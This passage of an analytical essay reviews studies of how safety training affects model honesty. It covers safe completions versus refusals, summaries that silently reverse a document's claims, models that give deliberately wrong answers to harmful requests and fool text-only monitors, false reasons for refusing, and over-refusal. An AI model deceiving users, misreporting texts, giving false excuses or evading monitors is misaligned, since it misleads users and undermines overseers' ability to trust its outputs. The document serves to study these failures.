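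*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of answer, using two wordings of a request for the electrical settings needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, answered one wording with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5, which was trained to offer safe alternatives, answered the other by withholding the settings but giving advice for people running a professional display.

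| Answer | Part of the answer | What a model must know to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Apology | Nothing |
| Short refusal | Statement that it can't help | Nothing about fireworks |
| Detailed safe answer | Reason for declining | Such settings could help someone cause harm |
| Detailed safe answer | Standards to follow | NFPA 1123 and 1126, two fire-safety standards, apply to these displays |
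| Detailed safe answer | Other rules | The local fire authority and the ATF, a US federal agency, also have requirements |
| Detailed safe answer | Manufacturer's data | Igniter datasheets list the relevant currents and tolerances |
| Detailed safe answer | Certified equipment | Manuals for certified firing systems specify wire lengths and battery types |

A large model probably knows all the facts in GPT-5's answer, but a small model trained on that answer may never have learned which standard covers fireworks. It could lower its loss by learning to write "NFPA" and a plausible number, and might then invent standards when someone asks about chemicals or medicines. If each detailed answer makes five factual claims and the small model doesn't know one of them, 1,000 such answers contain 1,000 claims it doesn't know, whereas 1,000 short refusals contain none.

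This is an inference from experiments on trivia and biographies. No study cited so far compares how often two copies of a model hallucinate when one is trained on short refusals and the other on detailed safe answers.

The risk also depends on where the training answers come from. Yuan and colleagues collected theirs from a reasoning model that had the safety policy in its prompt. If that model resembles the one being trained, most of the claims in its answers will be familiar to the trained model. Developers of small open models often use answers from a stronger model, as SafeChain did, and these are more likely to contain claims unfamiliar to the small model.

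Developers have a reason to prefer longer answers in safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety-training answers into the refusal and the rationale for it. Models trained on rationales alone, or on answers specific to the request, complied more often with harmless requests that look harmful. Using such answers reduces over-refusal but may also put more facts into the safety data.

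### Summaries that misreport a document

A model can also mislead people by misreporting what a text they have given it says. This is called unfaithfulness, whether or not the text is true. For example, a faithful summary of an article claiming that vaccines alter human DNA reports that claim, but may add a separate note that it is wrong.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents to test this. Each document has about 264 words and announces the conclusion of a large research study. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim. The confirming version makes a claim that models agree with, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun", and the opposing version makes the contrary claim. The documents cover three groups of topics:

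- safety topics (386 pairs), which are health misinformation, false science and stereotypes about groups of people
- factual and mathematical topics (248 pairs), where a false claim does no obvious harm
- contested topics (306 pairs), such as immigration policy, where a model should have no firm belief

The researchers asked 22 model checkpoints for one-sentence summaries and measured the difference

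$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{opposing}}$$

where each term is the percentage of summaries that reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was faithful to 99.0% of the confirming documents and 66.7% of the opposing ones, so its gap was 32.3 percentage points. That was the largest gap with a plain request for a summary, and the smallest was 3.8. A language model judged the summaries. On a sample of 100, its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful all matched the majority vote of five people.

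The gap generally grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for the 70B version. It stayed near zero on contested topics, which suggests that a model changes a claim only if it holds a firm belief.

The gap covers more than false statements. An unfaithful summary might weaken "confirmed" to "claims", call the claim false, add a correction or refuse the task. The most misleading kind reverses the claim without saying so. One document asserted that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, and GPT-4o's summary said that the research had found "no empirical evidence" for this. A reader would learn something true about mental illness but be misled about what the document said.

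Models with similar gaps can fail in different ways. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently reversed 1.3%, while the DPO version of Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 46.9%. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't give the reader a false account of the text, as a silent reversal does.

Silent reversals almost disappeared when Zahraei and colleagues used real text. Seven models summarised 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, with and without reasoning first, and produced only two reversals in 4,592 replies. The models mostly weakened the claims instead. The researchers suggest that informal posts make claims less forcefully than the invented research announcements did. The high reversal rates for those announcements may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use, though a model could still silently reverse claims when summarising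 confident but mistaken reports.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this failure from hallucination. They argue that a hallucinating model makes up content that isn't in the source, while an unfaithful one suppresses or changes content that is. The distinction is useful because the causes differ: a model that reverses a claim about vaccines has usually learned the facts, so giving it more knowledge wouldn't help. But the two failures overlap in the worst cases, as when GPT-4o's summary falsely attributed a finding to the document.

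### Growth of the gap during post-training

Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which show when the gap appears. The final stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| Model | Gap after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
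| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in all four models. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B's reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after DPO, and its hedging rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. These figures only partly support Zahraei and colleagues' claim that DPO replaces visible hedging with invisible reversals, because hedging increased and reversals were already more common than hedging before DPO.

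One hypothesis is that the preference data contain pairs in which the rejected answer faithfully summarizes a harmful claim. The model would then learn that repeating such a claim is worse than misreporting it. In a test for this kind of bias, Tulu 3's reward model scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful replies written from templates. It preferred the faithful reply in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics but only 78.6% of pairs on safety topics.

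The reward model was most biased against faithful replies about documents with plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. It scored the faithful reply higher in only 23.1% of those pairs. Such errors have nothing to do with safety, so the reward model may generally score true statements above accurate reports of false ones. But it scored faithful reports of false mathematics higher in most cases, so the pattern isn't consistent. The test also can't show what a model learned through DPO, because DPO doesn't need a reward model.

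### The same training without safety data

Zahraei and colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu 3 data with and without the safety examples to measure how much of the gap comes from safety data. For the version without them, they used another model to label every training answer and kept only those labelled with high confidence as containing no safety behaviour. They then repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the dataset to its original size and keep the amount of training the same.

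| Training | Safety score | Capability score | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and mathematics | Gap, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 88.2 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 49.6 | 59.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Without safety data, the gap on safety topics was 2.2 points smaller after SFT and 7.5 points smaller after DPO. The SFT difference is about eight documents out of 386 and could easily be chance. The DPO difference is about 29 documents and is more convincing, though it comes from a single pair of training runs.

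After DPO, the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because the gap on facts and mathematics grew by 4.2 points. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models without safety training rely more on their own knowledge when a document contradicts it, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

They call safety data "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but 32.9 points of the 40.4-point gap (about 81%) remained without it, which suggests a smaller role. DPO also increased the overall gap by almost as much without safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1 points). Most of the gap must come from something else, such as general preference data that reward correct statements, or from safety examples that the filter missed.

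When the researchers removed the safety data, the capability score was 7.9 points lower after SFT and 5.2 points lower after DPO. If safety data imposed a safety tax, removing it should have raised the score. But the drop doesn't show that refusals make a model more capable, because the filter removed any answer with a warning, a disclaimer or legal reasoning, along with answers it couldn't classify confidently. Many of these may have taught useful skills. The removed answers were also replaced with repeated examples, so the model saw less varied data.

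### Retraining on faithful summaries

A different set of preference pairs can produce a smaller gap. Zahraei and colleagues ran DPO on the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the standard DPO version under the same conditions. The new model summarised 86.7% of the opposing documents faithfully, up from 74.1%.

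However, the SFT model that both versions started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under those conditions. The new pairs did less damage than the standard ones, but they didn't improve on the starting point. Part of the benefit may come from simply leaving out the usual preference data. The researchers also didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so they can't say whether the change harmed either.

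Prompting for faithfulness had mixed results. An instruction to report only the document's content, without adding judgement, raised faithfulness to opposing documents by 17.5 points in GPT-4o but lowered it by 6.6 points in Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a harmful claim accurately and added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma's faithfulness on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

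### Plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests

Some models answer harmful requests with false information when they could openly refuse. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or would do no harm in practice. The study first appeared in September 2025, so its frontier models are no longer current.

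A model could give a wrong answer simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge. To distinguish such mistakes from dishonest replies, Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes reliably detected the dishonest replies. The researchers checked the probes on datasets with verifiable outcomes and also used their directions to steer the models. These results support the idea that the models represent dishonest answers differently from sincere ones.

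The monitors in the study that read only the text did much worse, and the dishonest replies fooled all of them. A jailbreak benchmark can therefore count a useless answer as a successful attack. If a monitor flags 40 of 100 replies as harmful but half of those 40 contain deliberate errors, only 20 of the attacks obtained real information. This is another reason to check jailbreak answers for accuracy before treating them as evidence that harmful knowledge persists.

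False instructions may hinder an attacker, and Panfilov and colleagues compare the behaviour to a honeypot, a decoy that wastes an intruder's time. But false instructions could also mislead an honest user whose request looks dangerous. A toxicologist, for example, would know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may rely on a plausible error.

It is unclear whether safety data cause this behaviour. Panfilov and colleagues found that it varied unpredictably even between models in the same family, with no apparent cause, although more capable models were better at it. They think it may result from training models to be both helpful and harmless, which conflict when a request is harmful. To test that explanation, researchers would need to train the same model with and without safety data, as Zahraei and colleagues did for summaries.

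### False reasons for refusing

A refusal can be misleading if the model gives a false reason. "I can't help with that" could mean that the model lacks the ability or that its developers don't want it to help. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 clearly had the ability, because it refused one wording of the request but gave a full technical answer to the other. Most users would probably understand the refusal as unwillingness, but a model's claim that it lacks a tool or a piece of knowledge is less ambiguous.

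When models refuse harmful requests, they seem to give ethical reasons more often than they claim to be unable to comply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the reasons they gave for not complying. Most of the models cited the harm or wrongness of the request rather than a lack of ability or their own rules. GPT-5.5's classifications differed from the human labels on 5 of the 77 refusals used to check it.

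Li and colleagues recorded the models' stated reasons for refusing but didn't test whether they were true. A claim to have no access to a user's files, for example, might be accurate. The requests were also clearly harmful, so there was an obvious ethical reason to give. False claims of inability may be more common when the real reason is a commercial or policy restriction that the model isn't supposed to discuss.

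*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a possible case of safety data producing false output. In one long conversation, a model refused requests on the grounds that a function was unavailable or that it needed access to internal documents. The paper argues that these refusals fit a policy of avoiding certain subjects better than a lack of ability. It links some of them to commercially sensitive limits on the product rather than general safety rules. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single conversation with one model, and the transcript can't show why the model refused. A stronger test would be to give the model a harmless task that needs the same function. If the model completed it, the earlier reason would be false.

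### Safe completions as an alternative

OpenAI's alternative to flat refusal, which it calls safe completions, rewards a model for being as useful as it can within the safety rules. Yuan and colleagues first use SFT to teach three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning with the reward

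$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A full answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A flat refusal with scores of 0.2 and 1 earns 0.2, and a detailed safe answer with scores of 0.7 and 1 earns 0.7.

The researchers compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful.

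The evaluation graded each reply as safe or unsafe, then scored the safe ones from 1 to 4 for how useful they seemed. Neither grade measures honesty, including whether a cited standard exists or whether the reason given for a refusal is true. The helpfulness reward favours transparent, well-reasoned refusals, which may discourage vague excuses. But it also favours answers with more content, so a grader who can't spot an invented standard would reward it as highly as a real one.

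The reward might discourage the deliberate errors that Panfilov and colleagues found. If the safety grader mistakes a wrong answer for a dangerous one, the answer scores close to 0, however helpful it seems. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. Comparing the factual accuracy of the two matched models would directly show whether safe completions make a model more or less truthful.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same attention heads

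In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues report that making a model more truthful can make it less safe. They trained a very small add-on for Llama 3 8B Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that leads to false answers. They then pushed the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength and measured its accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions.

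| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Most of the loss of safety and most of the gain in truthfulness occurred at strengths of 3 and above. Two existing methods for increasing truthfulness also raised the rate of harmful replies.

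Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cause by switching off attention heads one at a time and comparing how far the log probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head favours the wrong answer. They used the same method to find heads that favour refusals over harmful replies.

The two sets of heads overlapped noticeably. When the researchers altered the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model gave many more harmful replies. This supports their explanation that reducing the influence of heads linked to false answers also weakens refusal.

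A model that stops refusing can seem more truthful even when its new answers are unreliable. In the paper's example, the original model refuses to answer a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" reply lists crime rates and attributes them to the FBI. The rates include 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9, and the repeated digits suggest that the model invented them.

The trade-off can be avoided. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on common-sense questions and removed the part of each update that would affect its refusal features. The model then gave harmful replies to 0.58% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 9.23% after ordinary SFT. It also scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, slightly above its 34.8% before training.

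Honesty and safety can also decline together. Vaugrante et al. (2026), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, fine-tuned models to deceive users and found that the models became more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes. If the two always conflicted, training a model to deceive should have made it safer.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that aggressive safety training suppresses knowledge and increases hallucination, but most of their experiments changed truthfulness and measured refusal, not the reverse. Even if truthfulness and refusal share components, they may not affect each other in the same way, so strengthening refusal need not make a model less truthful. Their results include only one test that pushed a model towards false answers. In that test, the rate of harmful replies stayed the same on StrongReject and fell from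 0.8% to 0.2% on AdvBench, a difference of about three requests.

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing whether safety data itself produces false output. Training on safety data alone lowered their Qwen model's SimpleQA score, but the score may have fallen either because the model made more false statements or because it declined questions it used to get right.
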